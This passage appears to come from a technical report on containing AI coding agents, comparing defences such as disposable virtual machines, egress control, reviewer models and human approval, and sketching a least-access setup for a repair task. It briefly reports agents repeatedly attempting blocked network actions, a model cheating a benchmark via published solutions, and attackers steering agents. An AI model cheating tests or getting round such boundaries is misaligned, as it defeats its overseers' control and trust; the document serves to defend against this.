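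Better error messages could probably reduce the loss. The agents did not know about the limits, and runs that hit the network block made an average of 10.5 forbidden attempts. Haugland found that Cursor's agents coped better when error messages included the rule that had blocked them. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* (2026) likewise rejects a request immediately and returns the reason.

When a defence lowers an agent's benchmark score, part of the drop may occur because the agent can no longer cheat. *Arctic-SWE* cites a Cursor study in which one model's score on a programming benchmark fell from 87.1% to 73.0% after the researchers blocked access to published solutions.

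### Which failures each defence covers

The entries below are judgements based on these tests and the earlier audits, since no study has measured every combination.

| Defence | Misled command check | File run by the host | Local service | Kernel flaw | Network and credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny-by-default file rules | Limit the damage | Stop files outside the workspace | Little help | No help | Hide keys, if they cover reading |
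| Disposable virtual machine | Contains the damage | Stops it until somebody copies the file out | Stops it, if the machine can't reach the service | Contains it, if the machine shares little of the disk | No help |
| Egress control | Limits theft | No help | Helps if it covers local connections | No help | Blocks unapproved destinations |
| Keys outside the sandbox | Limit theft | No help | No help | No help | Prevent copying but not misuse |
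| Protected settings | No help | Stop the listed files | No help | No help | No help |
| Staged changes | Undo file damage | Delay it until the user accepts | No help | No help | No help |
| Checks before each action | May have failed already | Help if a rule covers the file | Help if a rule covers the service | No help | Work well for narrow tools |

A disposable machine, egress control and keys kept outside the machine together cover every column of the table at least partly. They don't stop an agent from damaging the project it is supposed to edit. Preventing that requires a person or a model that understands the task.

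### Approval, judgement or isolation

Human approval is most useful when the answer depends on something only the user knows, such as whether an old settings file holds the only copy of a password. Users tire of prompts, so a few questions about consequences should work better than many questions about commands. NVIDIA also treats approval as a rarely used fallback. It wants new approval for every exception, because an attacker could exploit a permission the user once gave for a good reason.

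A second model can review far more actions than a person can, and can judge actions that no rule covers. In the test by Zhu and colleagues, adding such a reviewer cut attack effects from 95.6% to 29.2%. Average completed work fell from 95.4% to 77.1%, though Claude Code's did not fall. A reviewer model is the best option for actions that the boundary has to permit, such as deleting files during a clean-up. But 29.2% is still high, and the classifier errors described earlier suggest that a determined attacker would do better.

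Enforced isolation limits an agent and every child process it starts, even if an attacker fully controls the model. Engineers can test the boundary and fix a flaw for all users at once, whereas a reviewing model may fail again when an attack is reworded. Isolation should therefore come first, with a model to review what happens inside the boundary and a person to decide what leaves it. Isolation is hardest to arrange when the task needs something from outside the boundary.

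### The least access for one task

Suppose the failing login tests belong to a private repository, and the agent has to install packages before it can run them. In the developer's terminal, the agent might have unrestricted network access and a GitHub token that covers every repository the developer can use, which is much more than the task needs.

| Need | Least access |
|---|---|
| Read the code | A trusted program copies this one repository into a new virtual machine with no shared folders |
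| Install packages | A package server offers only the versions in the project's lock file, which records exactly what the project uses |
| Run the tests | The agent has a full shell in the machine, with test data and no real keys |
| Contact the model | A proxy adds the key and rejects requests with any other key |
| Return the repair | A program outside takes the changes and proposes them on a new branch |

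The machine can have one network policy during setup and a stricter one from the agent's first command, as in *Avalon-M1*. Packages can run code during installation, so that step should also happen inside the machine.

The package server needs a firewall and separation between runs, both of which OpenAI's package server lacked. It should also serve packages from stored copies and never forward the agent's requests, since a request for an invented package could carry private source code outside.

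The GitHub token stays with the outside program, works only for this repository, and can't merge anything. Singh and Srinivasa needed a filter because their agent could access a secret that the destination was not supposed to receive. Here, any secret on the machine is already in the private repository, so the proposed changes can't reveal a new one to it.

The build server has to treat the new branch as untrusted and test it without access to the keys used for publishing. Otherwise the attacker's access would grow again as soon as the server ran the code. The outside program should also set aside changes to hooks, editor tasks and build settings for a person to review before any program on the host applies them.

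With this access, the agent can install the packages, repair the code, run the tests fifty times and propose the result without prompting the developer. It has to stop only if the repair needs a package that isn't on the list, which the developer can then add. An attacker who steers the agent can still weaken the login check, so somebody has to read the proposed change before merging it.
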